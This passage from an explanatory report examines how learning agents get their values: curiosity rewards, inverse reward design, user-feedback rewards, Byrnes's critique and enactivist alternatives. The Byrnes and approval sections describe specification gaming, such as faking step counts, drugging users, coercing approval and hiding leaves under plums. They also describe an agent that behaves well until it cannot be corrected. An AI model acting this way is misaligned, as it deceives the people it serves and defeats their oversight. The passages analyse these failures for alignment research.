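Walking would have been a good result by Merrick's standard, but the robot received no reward for getting anywhere. A useless sequence earned the same reward as a useful one if both were equally novel, interesting or instructive.

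The same indifference could be dangerous in the scrapyard. A robot that seeks novelty would find its first puddle of coolant more rewarding than its thousandth plum. A robot that seeks learning progress might find coolant even more rewarding, because its battery would behave in unfamiliar ways as its fuel cell corroded. The robot would predict this behavior badly at first and then better, and each improvement would earn reward, even though it was learning to predict its own breakdown.

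Defenders can reply that curiosity is only part of a value system and that other rewards should limit it. This seems right, and the bird's best reward worked this way. But only the reward of 0.147 for eating made a worm worth more to the bird than an empty corridor. If the other rewards don't register an outcome, such as corrosion, curiosity gives the agent no basis for judging it.

### Environments that selection never sampled

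The outer loop could search for a better balance by comparing robots with different mixtures of curiosity and caution. However, it can compare them only in the environments where they have operated, and rare environments have little effect on which mixture it selects.

Suppose a robot with a taste sensor delivers 100 baskets of fruit in an ordinary orchard but only 20 in an orchard with coolant. Another robot also has a corrosion sensor, and delivers 98 baskets in either orchard because the extra equipment slows it down. If a fraction p of the orchards contain coolant, the first robot delivers 100 − 80p baskets on average, which is more than 98 when p is below 0.025. In a sample without coolant, the corrosion sensor only reduces deliveries, and selection favours the robot without it whenever fewer than one orchard in 40 contains coolant.

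The same is true of Zheng and colleagues' learned reward function, which discouraged visits to B because B was never worth more than 0 in training. If B became valuable in a new environment, the agent might not go there often enough to find out.

A designer can sample a wider range of environments, including orchards with coolant, acid or broken glass. This helps with dangers that the designer has thought of or that a varied simulation happens to produce. Natural selection has tested water-breeding insects' attraction to polarised light in far more environments, but until recently none of them contained roads, which also reflect polarised light.

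The outer loop could also keep running after the environment changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) explores this in a simulation where agents learn while a simplified form of evolution alters their rewards. Like animals, these agents have to learn as they go and cannot replay past choices to improve on them. This kind of selection does eventually respond to the new environment, but only through the agents that fail there. A fleet of robots could adapt to coolant in this way by losing the robots that drank it, but a robot on its own could not.

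## Getting the missing judgement from people

A mechanic who knows what coolant does to fuel cells could warn the whole fleet before any robot drank it. The warning wouldn't depend on a taste sensor, so it could contradict one. Several researchers therefore propose that people supply the judgements a robot's innate value system lacks. Their proposals differ mainly in how those judgements affect the robot's reward.

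### Rewards that depend on other people

Rolf and Crook start from a robot that sets its own goals. The state that its value function rates highest becomes a candidate goal, whether or not that state is familiar. A household robot with no chores left might predict that its owner would be grateful for a cake, and bake one. The robot can also get a candidate goal from an instruction, and it checks that goal against the same value function before adopting it.

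Some of the rewards behind these predictions would concern only the robot, such as pain, curiosity and keeping itself running. Rolf and Crook add social rewards for acceptance, empathy and obedience, which depend on how people react to the robot. If the grower scolds the fruit-gathering robot for eating the last plum, the scolding lowers its reward, even if the designer never thought of the grower. The robot's value function can then also predict a lower reward for eating the last pear.

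In Rolf and Crook's main example of what could go wrong, an owner sends a household robot to fetch money from a cash machine. At home the robot is allowed to take any object its owner wants, so it might have no concept of property. If it can't get the machine to pay out, it might see nothing wrong with stealing the money.

Suppose the robot forecasts a reward of 1 for bringing the money home and −0.1 for the effort. It then forecasts 0.9 for theft, the same as for a withdrawal, because nobody has ever objected to anything it took. A victim's anger would correct the forecast, but only after the theft. Social rewards also depend on someone reacting, so the robot would receive none if it drank coolant alone in a scrapyard.

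Rolf and Crook admit that a robot that learned its ethics this way could pick up human failings. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. A robot that finds obedience and acceptance rewarding could behave just as badly around the wrong people. They don't argue that anyone should build such robots, and they tested none. They think we may have to accept human flaws in a robot with human-level autonomy while nobody has a complete set of ethical rules to give it.

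### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes more use of a judgement the designer has already given. A designer who writes a reward, tests it and is satisfied has shown that it leads to good behaviour in the design environment, but may not have wanted the same reward to apply in a different environment, such as a scrapyard.

The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, in four steps:

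1. It starts with a range of candidates for the intended reward and a probability for each.
2. It works out how it would behave in the design environment if it followed the written reward.
3. It raises the probability of candidates under which this behaviour scores well compared with what other written rewards would have produced.
4. In a new environment, it looks for behaviour that is acceptable under all the candidates that are still plausible.

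The third step relies on a model of how designers choose rewards:

P(written reward | intended weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here φ (phi) lists how much of each feature, such as sweetness or energy, the robot collects on average when it follows the written reward in the design environment. The product w·φ is the value of this behaviour under the intended weights. The designer's skill is β (beta), and a designer with a high β rarely writes a reward that leads to poor behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

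Suppose the fruit-gathering robot's written reward, in which sweet counts as 1, leads it to eat ten plums on a trip, collecting 10 units of sweetness and 10 of energy. Suppose the only other reward the designer could have written would have made the robot ignore plums and collect nothing. If the intended weights w1 and w2 add up to 1, the first reward leads to a trip worth 10 and the second to a trip worth 0. With β at 0.5, the designer is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely to write the first reward as the second. If the intended weights add up to −1, the odds are reversed. Since the designer wrote the first reward, candidate weights that add up to 1 become about 148 times more probable relative to those that add up to −1.

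But the written reward still can't separate candidates that add up to the same number. If the three pairs of weights considered earlier for the orchard were equally probable at the start, they still are:

| | w1 = 1, w2 = 0 | w1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.5 | w1 = 0, w2 = 1 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coolant | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chestnut | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

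A robot that went by the average would still drink coolant if there were no plums around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning by the average amounts to planning with a single, averaged set of weights, which ignores what the robot has learned about its uncertainty. Their robot instead chooses the behaviour with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little from one candidate to another.

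In the table, the worst case for coolant is 0, the same as for leaving it alone. But the orchard also didn't determine the weight on damage. If the candidates include damage weights of −10, 0 and 10, the worst case for the corrosive coolant is −10, and the robot avoids the puddle without anyone having to tell it about coolant.

The same caution would keep the robot from eating chestnuts. Their worst-case value is 0, so if it had no plums left, it could run out of power in a wood full of usable food. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. In this example, one answer could settle two weights. If the designer says that a chestnut is worth 1, then w2 must be 1 and w1 must be 0, so the sweetness of coolant is worth nothing. The robot would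 need to ask another question to learn the weight on damage.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot considers only the three candidates in the table and measures every option relative to drinking the coolant. Drinking then scores 0 under all three, while walking away scores −1, −0.5 or 0. The worst case for walking away is −1, so the cautious robot drinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average behaviour from the design environment worked best. They suspect it did so because their test worlds resembled the training world, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

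In the lava simulations, this kind of robot avoided the lava, and when the two sensors disagreed it headed for the target that both recognised. But the method works only if at least one candidate is close to the intended reward. The paper's example is a robot that senses terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of three colours probably can't express what the designer wants from grass, dirt and lava. The fruit-gathering robot is even worse off with only a taste sensor, because every candidate it can express must score coolant like a plum.

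### Purposes for curious robots

Inverse reward design starts with a reward that somebody wrote for a known task, but a developmental robot's users may think of tasks later. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, worry that a robot driven by curiosity will spend its time on skills those users don't need, and that it might search someone's bag or break something fragile. They propose guiding its exploration with a purpose, meaning whatever a designer or user wants from the robot.

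"Fruits sorted into different containers" is such a purpose. It applies in any kitchen because it names no particular fruit or container. Baldassarre and colleagues use "desire" for the robot's own version of a purpose. A desire is a need if the designer builds it in, such as the need for a charged battery, and a mission if the robot learns it from a user. In each new place, the robot has to find out which states satisfy the desire, such as apples in the basket and pears on the plate. The robot and the user are aligned if the same states satisfy both, even though they perceive those states through different senses.

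In the mathematical version, the user's purpose assigns a utility, a number for desirability, to each result as the user represents it. An alignment function f matches each result as the robot represents it, m, to one of the user's, and the robot takes over the user's number:

utility of m for the robot = utility of f(m) for the user

If the robot represents both plums and the puddle of coolant as "something sweet", m is the same for both. A function has only one output for each input, so no choice of f could make the robot share both the user's liking for plums and their dislike of coolant.

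Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot could infer a mission from examples of the desired result, or that the user could state it in words. Words would let them share a purpose directly, although the user and the robot might still connect the same sentence with different states. Either way, the robot needs a built-in criterion for learning missions from people. It therefore still relies on its innate values to learn from people's judgements, and a designer has to decide in advance what will count as a judgement.

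An imagined scenario shows how a user might refine a robot's purpose. The robot gains utility from being near a smiling person and from recharging when its battery is low. Its user wants it to visit people during the day, so they add a utility of 1 for each daytime visit. The robot still visits people at night, when they are asleep, because nothing discourages it. The user then adds up to 1 for recharging at night and −10 for visiting at night, so doing both in one night scores −9. The robot can still recharge during the day without a penalty, and the user may need another rule to prevent that.

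Baldassarre and colleagues chose the robot's movements themselves, so the scenario illustrates the framework but doesn't test it. The user's additions start to look like the growing set of rules that Rolf and Crook wanted to avoid. The user has the advantage of making each addition after watching the robot, but has to notice every gap.

### Feedback that adjusts the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want the adjustment to happen without new rules. They object to the usual practice of having experts rate an AI system's proposals before anyone has tried them, because the system then can't discover anything better than what the experts already appreciate. They would rather reward the system for the consequences of its proposals, for example by asking people who ate a cake whether it was tasty instead of having an expert guess from the recipe.

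In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top level and signals from the world at the lower one. It resembles the selection of rewards over many lifetimes, except that a single agent can benefit within its own lifetime.

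Suppose the fruit-gathering robot's network starts with a weight of 1 on sweetness and 0 on the charge that a meal adds. The catalyst wears out, the robot fills up on useless plums, and the designer finds it with a flat battery and reports dissatisfaction. If the network then changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the reward for a useless plum falls from 1 to 0.2, and the reward for a chestnut that charges the battery rises from 0 to 0.8. This one report changes the reward for every later meal, so a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning.

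A complaint doesn't identify the faulty signal, so the network may need several complaints before it finds the right weights. The network also can't put weight on a signal it doesn't receive, such as corrosion in a robot without a corrosion sensor. And the feedback has to arrive in time. If coolant ruins a fuel cell in ten days and the designer visits once a month, the first complaint comes after the cell is ruined.

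Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own for long periods bring new risks, since people have fewer chances to intervene. But they argue that learning from experience could also make such agents safer. Their agent would adjust when hardware breaks or society changes, which can leave a fixed system badly adapted. It could also notice when its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change it. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. Under their proposal, signs of human concern would modify the reward long before that point. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system, but they add that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

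### The fitness tracker on the paint shaker

In April 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give agents of this kind safe motives, published a detailed reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that such agents may become very powerful, but argues that the proposed reward would make them dangerous.

His main objection is specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. If "steps taken" means steps registered by a fitness tracker, an AI could take the tracker from its user and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the AI could drug the user. It could also force the user to exercise endlessly. An AI that had to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

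Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that user feedback would correct such a reward. He pictures their proposal as "good" and "bad" buttons that adjust the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements of the world. He thinks a capable AI could game the reward under every possible setting of the weights, so choosing cleverly among the settings wouldn't help.

Making people's feedback the goal doesn't solve the problem either. An AI rewarded for approval could force people to approve, or exploit the way their approval is measured. The same goes for signs of happiness and distress. So the feedback can end up rewarding the appearance of success. Huang and Weng's robot could learn two opposite habits from its "Good" and "Bad" buttons because only the trainer could press them. If the robot could reach the "Good" button, it could learn to press that instead.

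Engineers already correct misbehaving agents by switching them off, changing the reward and retraining them. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Being switched off or altered would prevent the agent from achieving its goals, so it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

He also argues that our experience with people and chatbots makes us too optimistic here. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and the chatbots of 2025 got much of their behaviour from imitating human text. An agent trained mainly by reward from the world would have neither source of kindness, unless someone found out how to build the social drives in. This is relevant to at least one real project, Silver's new company, which Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes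 as training agents with no human data, guided by the ideas in his paper with Sutton.

### How far the objection reaches

Byrnes supports his claim about the snake pit with examples and a challenge. He invites anyone to write down a reward for human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could game it. This is a reasonable way to test proposals, but it doesn't prove that every possible reward would fail. A combination of signals is harder to fake than one. For example, a step tracker attached to a paint shaker will record steps, but a medical check-up won't show any improvement in the user's health. The disagreement is partly about whether designers can keep cheating harder than honest success as agents become more capable. Byrnes expects them to fail eventually.

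Silver gave a version of the defence in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress when it began to make too many paperclips, and would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. His reply works for an agent that makes an honest mistake people can see, but not for one that gains by preventing people from showing distress.

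Sutton told a conference that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Even if that is true, it doesn't affect what an agent would learn from a reward for recorded steps.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay offers a more specific defence. In many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people might reliably judge work they couldn't do themselves. The commenter also thinks developers may have to solve much of the gaming problem anyway, because agents that cheat won't become very capable. Byrnes replies that people also accept wrong arguments, as the long disagreements among AI safety researchers show, and that a powerful enough AI could manipulate or threaten whoever does the checking.

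Byrnes concedes that if an agent keeps learning, an unfamiliar situation becomes familiar as soon as the agent has tried it, and the reward can then correct its forecasts. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Drinking the coolant is close to irreversible, since each drink does lasting damage. Feedback from people is therefore most useful when they can see the outcome and the robot can recover from it.

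Much of the objection also depends on the agent understanding people well enough to deceive or coerce them. The fruit-gathering robot is far from understanding people that well, but it could still accidentally learn to game its feedback.

### Approval as a measurement

A robot can measure signs of approval, such as a button press, a smile or the words "well done", but it can't directly sense the person's considered judgement of the outcome. Approval is therefore a proxy for that judgement, as sweetness was for energy. It covers far more outcomes than sweetness does, because people can respond to events that no designer listed. But it depends on what people notice, and a visitor who mistook the coolant for plum juice might praise the robot for finding it.

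Suppose the grower gives the robot a reward of 1 for every basket that looks full of plums. Filling a basket with plums takes three hours. One day some leaves fall into the basket, and the robot covers them with a layer of plums in one hour. The grower glances at the top and approves. At this rate, the robot gets a reward of 3 in the time it used to get 1. Ordinary learning will make it repeat what it did, even if it has no idea what the grower believes and no intention to deceive.

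The grower can tip out some of the baskets and give −3 for each one with leaves in it. If the grower checks a fraction p of the baskets, a basket of leaves earns 1 − 4p on average, and three of them earn 3 − 12p. Honest work earns more only if the grower checks more than one basket in six. If the robot could fake six baskets in three hours, the grower would have to check more than five in 24, or about one in five. Checks also miss faults that the grower can't see. If the robot picks plums that look perfect but rot within a week, only a later complaint from a customer would reveal the problem. Silver and Sutton's preference for judging consequences makes sense here, but the complaint may come after the robot has picked the whole orchard.

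### Networks that stand in for people

Having people judge everything a robot does would take too much labour, so engineers often train a network to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The network's own design environment is the set of cases that people judged, but the network will also give a number for any other case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a simple judge of this kind in the more realistic version of their lava world. The robot received 50 measurements for each patch of ground, but no label such as "grass" or "lava". The designer intended values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers used 1,000 examples of these three kinds of terrain to fit a formula that predicted the value from the measurements. The examples did not include lava, which produced a different pattern of measurements, so the formula gave it an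 arbitrary value. A robot that maximised the predicted reward was likely to end up in the lava.

A robot that used inverse reward design with the same formula mostly stayed out of the lava. Many other formulas would have led to equally good behaviour on familiar terrain, and some of them gave lava a low value, so the worst case was bad enough to keep the robot away. The robot did better because it considered several possible formulas, when a single one would have given lava a value with no sign of uncertainty.

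Every method did worse when the reward depended on the classifier's labels. This setting made the cautious robot's task harder, because it had to infer from behaviour planned on the labels which rewards over the raw measurements the designer might have meant. The order of these results is more informative than their size, because the world contained only one kind of surprise. A judge trained on people's verdicts about plums and stones would be in the same position when it encountered coolant. To be useful, it would have to recognise that it had seen nothing like coolant before and pass the question back to a person.

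## The case against a separate value system

In all the proposals so far, one part of the agent, or a person standing in for it, judges outcomes, while another part produces behaviour. The proposals differ in what information the judging part should receive. Several researchers, many of them at the University of Sussex, think it is a mistake to separate judging from producing behaviour.

### Rutkowska's objections

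The psychologist Julie Rutkowska, who coined the phrase "buck passing to evolution", made this case in a 1997 paper, *What's value worth?* According to Rohde and Di Paolo, she found value modules fragile and too restrictive about what an agent can find meaningful. She gave her reasons at greater length in a 1996 talk, *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*.

She wanted to explain how infants learn to reach, grasp and crawl without assuming that the finished skills are innate. These skills vary more than that assumption suggests. Some infants sit cross-legged and pull themselves along with their arms, and people born with limbs damaged by thalidomide routinely grasp things with their legs and feet.

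Darwin III's learning depended on a built-in value for having the hand near the object. Rutkowska compares this value to a goal in a traditional AI program. The value determines when the agent has succeeded, though it doesn't plan the movements, and it comes from an observer's description of the task. Attributing the value to evolution doesn't explain how evolution produced it.

She also asks whether Darwin III acquired reaching or only refined it. Young chicks peck all around a grain at first, and their pecks cluster more tightly over a couple of weeks. In a 1950s experiment, chicks wore prisms that shifted their view sideways. Their pecks still clustered more tightly, but to one side of the grain. Practice made the chicks more consistent without correcting their aim, which suggests that they were refining a skill they already had. Darwin III's training records look much like the chicks'.

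Rutkowska's last objection concerns a real robot built by Scheier and Pfeifer, which learned which objects to grasp, push or ignore. Grasping and pushing each needed a built-in value. The robot could have slapped or shaken an object by chance, but no value would have strengthened the habit. Infants readily learn to do both, and she doubts that they have an innate value for every behaviour they settle into. A value for "hand near object" would also not help a child who grasps with her feet.

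This objection works against values tied to a particular behaviour, but a sweet taste is rewarding however the plum got to the sensor. A reward for learning progress could also encourage slapping and shaking, at least until the results became predictable. Rutkowska accepts that something like reinforcement may be essential to development, and in the 1997 paper she called for "some more general purpose style of value". But very general values tend to give an agent little guidance.

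The objection that a separate value system only shifts the question of where judgement comes from matters most to theories that claim to answer that question. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) raise it again for reinforcement learning in *Re-biologizing RL*, where they consider evolution a necessary but insufficient account of agency. The objection matters less to an engineer, because a taste for sweetness guides a robot equally well whether or not anyone can explain its origin.

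### An agent that rates its own progress

Rohde and Di Paolo built an agent whose value signal lost its meaning when it was used to direct learning. Their report is undated, but *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) cites the experiment as work from 2006.

The agent was a simulated two-wheeled disc, 4 units across, with a light sensor on each side. The sensors were either on or off, so neither could measure how far away a light was. Each covered half a circle, and their fields overlapped in front of the agent. In every trial, four to six lights appeared one after another, 40 to 120 units away.

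The researchers used artificial evolution to design the small neural network that controlled the agent. A network scored well if it brought the agent to the lights and produced a number that tracked how close the agent was to them. The number had no effect on the agent's movements. It stood in for the brain signals that neuroscientists interpret as value.

The researchers chose one evolved agent for close study because it was simple and used the most common strategy. It had no memory to speak of, and its estimate depended only on which sensors were on:

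| Sensors on | Movement | Estimate | When this happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 | Before it found the light |
| Right only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 | Before it found the light |
| Both | Almost straight ahead | About 0.5 | During the approach |
| Left only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 | Briefly during the approach, then constantly at the light |

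Treating a light on the left as good and a light on the right as bad makes little sense as a rule for judging success. Yet the estimate tracked how close the agent was to the light very well.

The way the agent moved explains this. It turned right until its left sensor came on, then approached the light in nearly straight stretches separated by short left turns. Both sensors were on during the straight stretches, and the right one switched off at each turn. The stretches became shorter as the agent got closer. When it arrived, it circled the light anticlockwise with only the left sensor on.

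Suppose both sensors are on 80 per cent of the time early in the approach and 20 per cent near the end. The average estimate then rises from 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, and reaches 0.8 when the agent is circling. The way the agent moved made its sensor readings depend on distance, even though the network contained no measure of distance.

Once, a new light happened to appear on the agent's left, and the estimate was immediately high although the light was still far away. This was an error by the researchers' distance measure, but they prefer to see it as justified optimism because the agent was about to reach the light. The estimate was a poor reward but a reasonable forecast, in the terms used for the fruit-gathering robot.

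### Semantic drift

In the next experiment, the researchers used the estimate to guide a process that stood in for learning. They kept the estimating part of the network fixed and let only the three connections from the sensors to the motors evolve. They also replaced the original fitness measure with the agent's own estimate, so evolution now favoured whatever behaviour produced a high estimate.

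The agent soon became worse at seeking light, although the connections had changed very little. After 50 generations, the agent was avoiding the light and driving around it in a large circle.

The table shows why. An agent that circles anticlockwise has the light on its left, where only the left sensor can detect it. This is true whether the circle is 5 or 100 units from the light, so both circles earn 0.8. Approaching the light lowers the agent's average, because the straight stretches earn only 0.5.

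Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift, the loss of a value signal's original meaning as the behaviour around it changes. Activation of the left sensor alone indicated that the agent had reached the light, as long as it approached lights in its old way. Each change in behaviour weakened that connection, and the weakened signal then selected further changes.

Semantic drift is another way a criterion can end up outside its design environment. The fruit-gathering robot's sweetness criterion failed only after the robot wandered into a scrapyard. Here the lights and sensors did not change, but the agent's own learning led it into situations where its criterion didn't work. A criterion's design environment therefore includes any habits of the agent that the criterion relies on.

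Agents that evolved both to seek lights and to estimate their progress were worse at seeking lights than agents that evolved only to seek them. To find out why, the researchers started with good light-seekers and evolved the ability to estimate progress in them. In one condition the light-seeking behaviour stayed fixed, and in the other it could keep evolving. The researchers expected the second condition to produce better results, because behaviour could adjust to make estimation easier, but average scores for both seeking and estimating were higher when behaviour was fixed. When it could evolve, good solutions kept appearing and disappearing, apparently because even small changes in movement disrupted the estimate.

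Some adjustment may still be necessary, because one of the good light-seekers moved in a way that didn't seem to allow any estimate of its progress.

The researchers also evolved agents in which the estimating neuron could influence the rest of the network. In some of them, light-seeking came to depend on this neuron, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the agent steer. A neuroscientist studying the neuron would find that its activity matched the agent's success and that damaging it ruined the behaviour. Both findings would suggest a value system even though the neuron was helping to steer, so similar evidence from living brains could mislead too.

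### How far the result reaches

Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system", one that depends on the body's ongoing activity as theirs did, is a contradiction in terms. They argue that a value system can work only if it is completely separate from behaviour and has a meaning fixed in advance, and they doubt that any part of a living body meets those conditions.

The experiment doesn't support such a general claim, mainly because the estimate evolved to describe how one kind of behaviour was going, not to guide learning. The researchers only later used it to guide learning. In the simulations by Damoulas and colleagues, by contrast, reward functions survived only if the agents that learned from them did well afterwards. A reward for seeing light on the left would probably not have survived, because agents that learned from it would have driven in wide circles.

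The agent also had nothing to learn in this task. It could already find lights, so most changes to its connections could only make it worse. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the task neither involved nor required long-term adaptation, and they say it is crucial to change this in later experiments. A fairer test would weaken one motor halfway through the agent's life, then compare how well the agent recovers when guided by a signal evolved to describe behaviour or by one evolved to improve behaviour.

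Finally, the decay occurred in one very small network with on-off sensors. It shows that a signal can track success closely and still be useless for guiding learning, but not how often this happens in animals or larger robots. Di Paolo and colleagues sound more cautious a year later, when they call the deterioration "hardly surprising" given how the signal worked, and say that value systems aren't guaranteed to work without further assumptions.

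### Why keep the judge separate?

A defender of value systems would supply those further assumptions. A value system should sense something that stays informative however the agent moves. Darwin VII's "taste" for a block, for example, was the same whichever way the robot had approached it. If the light-seeking agent had been able to measure brightness, its value system would have scored a wide circle lower than a tight one.

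Separation also prevents the learning process from raising the agent's score by changing what the score means. The light-seeking experiment can also be used to argue for separation. Light-seeking evolved and persisted while the simulator selected survivors using its own distance measure, but decayed when the researchers replaced that measure with one that depended on behaviour. Similarly, Rutkowska had noticed that colleagues who doubted that genes fix how an individual performs still gave their simulations a fitness function, because without one their agents acquired nothing.

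Separate value systems are also much easier to compare than values spread through everything an agent does. Merrick could compare novelty, interest and competence on one robot because her neural network architecture let different value systems work with the same learning method.

Rohde and Di Paolo doubt that a living body could keep its value system separate from the rest of the organism. Living tissue constantly replaces its material, and sooner or later some random change will alter the setting in which the value system operates. The rest of the organism only follows the value system, so it cannot detect the change.

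But a judge can change and still be useful, as long as it changes more slowly than the behaviour it trains, or for different reasons. The rats that had never lacked salt show that a link between taste and bodily need can remain usable in adult animals, even though their bodies had been replacing material all their lives. Several innate signals can also correct one another, as when illness corrects a liking for a sweet taste. The worry is more serious for an agent with a single signal and a long life. If wax slowly coated the fruit-gathering robot's taste sensor, its sweetness readings would shift, and a value system with only that sensor could not detect the change.

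### Value without a module

The alternative comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that took shape in *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists hold that living things make sense of the world through what they do to keep themselves going. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo apply this idea to preferences. They write that a preference both constrains and is shaped by what the agent does, and that it isn't located anywhere in the agent's architecture.

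Di Paolo and colleagues give the fullest enactive account of value, in a report that became a book chapter in 2010. They start from processes that sustain themselves, could fail, and mark themselves off as distinct things by continuing. They define a situation's value as how much it helps or threatens such a process. Their main example is a living cell. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the reacting substances together. Food is good for the cell because it keeps this cycle going, and no part of the cell has to label it as good.

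They defend this account with a thought experiment. If a module created an organism's values, a mutation in the module could make poison good for the organism, even while the poison was killing it. They find this absurd. They argue that poison is bad for the organism because of the kind of system the organism is, and that poison could become good only if the whole organism changed so that it thrived on poison.

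Something like this can happen with a drug. A patient takes increasing doses over the course of an illness. Eventually he can survive amounts that would kill most people, and he would die without the drug. Its value to his body has reversed because his body as a whole now works differently, not because a separate module changed that value.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "value". Di Paolo and colleagues use it for what is actually good for the organism, which is a standard in this report's terms. Edelman's value systems contain a criterion, which may not match the standard. On that reading the mutant is not absurd, because its criterion can reward poison even though the poison kills it.

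The enactive account has an answer to the charge that it merely defers the problem. Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, defines a process's function by what it contributes now to keeping the system going, regardless of the history of the system's ancestors. He argues that self-maintenance is more basic than natural selection, because an organism has to exist and maintain itself before selection can act on it. The drug, for example, now helps keep the patient alive, although evolution never prepared anyone to need it.

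### Does this help judge something new?

Self-maintenance gives an organism a standard that covers events nobody foresaw, because anything that damages the organism is bad for it, whether or not the organism senses it. But the organism still has to find out which events damage it. Di Paolo and colleagues recognise that a system can keep itself going, and even withstand disturbances, without monitoring its own condition. To make sense of its situation, it must detect at least some of the changes that bring it closer to breakdown, and act against them.

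Living things that maintain themselves also face the problem of proxies. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will also swim towards saccharin, which doesn't feed it. The robot that drank sweet coolant made much the same mistake. Di Paolo and colleagues use the bacterium to show that an organism can give significance to a sign that isn't directly related to its metabolism, and can therefore be deceived.

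The most relevant experiment, by Di Paolo in 2000, used another light-seeking agent, but this agent's neurons changed their own connections whenever their activity left a target range. Artificial evolution selected agents that approached lights and kept their neurons within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change that no agent had experienced during evolution. The agent moved away from the light at first, but over time it began to approach it again.

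The swap made the agent steer the wrong way, which pushed its neurons' activity out of its stable range. Their connections kept changing until the activity was stable again. Evolution had linked stable activity to approaching lights, so restoring stability tended to make the agent approach lights again, without a separate module to signal that it was failing.

This is an impressive recovery from an unforeseen change in the body, and it is nearly the reverse of semantic drift, since changes in the connections restored light-seeking. However, the light was as good for the agent after the swap as before, so the agent had found a new way to reach an outcome whose worth hadn't changed. If lights began to burn the agent without disturbing its neurons, nothing in this mechanism would make it stay away. Evolution also set up the link between stability and light-seeking, using a fitness function that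 a person wrote. Barandiaran, who built on this work, calls this kind of self-adjustment a candidate for a "general purpose value system", which suggests that the value system may have been spread through the network rather than removed.

Barandiaran came closer to testing how agents respond when the worth of something changes. He evolved agents with self-adjusting networks to forage where a food source could be profitable or poisonous. The networks' connections changed during encounters that mattered to the agents' survival, and those changes determined which strategy the agents followed afterwards. So such an agent can learn which foods to seek without a separate value module. But the networks evolved for a task that already included poison, so these results don't show how they would respond to a kind of harm they hadn't evolved with.

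The best argument for the enactive approach is that harm may be easier to notice in a machine whose parts depend on one another. Corrosion in the fuel cell might weaken the motors, which would change how the robot moved and push its neurons out of range. The robot would then have a sign of trouble even if nobody had listed corrosion as a danger or installed a sensor for it. But the sign would come after some of the damage, and it wouldn't identify the coolant as the cause. The network would change its connections until its activity settled, which could happen while the robot was still drinking the coolant.

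Most robots don't qualify for enactive value. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system whose designer has fully specified it, and which can't rebuild itself through its own activity, can only follow the laws in its design. On this view, the coolant is bad for the designer, who wants a working robot, but not for the robot. To make it bad for the robot, an engineer would need to build a machine that produces and repairs itself, which is far more than adding a sensor.

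Di Paolo and colleagues reject the idea that all values reduce to metabolism. A smoker's habit doesn't serve survival as breathing does, and when someone takes an overdose to end their life, their body still works to stay alive. They think that habits, social life and a person's sense of self may also generate values, but they leave open how these values combine in one individual and what happens when they conflict.

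## Can an innate criterion recognise what the agent later learns?

People judge much of their social life with concepts they had to learn, such as friendship, betrayal and death, but their innate criterion existed before they learned any of them. The designer of the fruit-gathering robot would face the same problem if they wanted it to dislike damaging other people's property. While the robot is still on the workbench, the designer can connect its taste sensor to the reward, because the sensor has a known wire. But the robot has no concept of property yet, and nobody can say where in its network that concept will form.

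A learned cue can come to trigger the value system through acquired value, but the agent's own experience determines which cues do so. The dispute is over whether evolution or a designer can arrange in advance for a particular learned concept to matter to the agent.

### A concept with no fixed address

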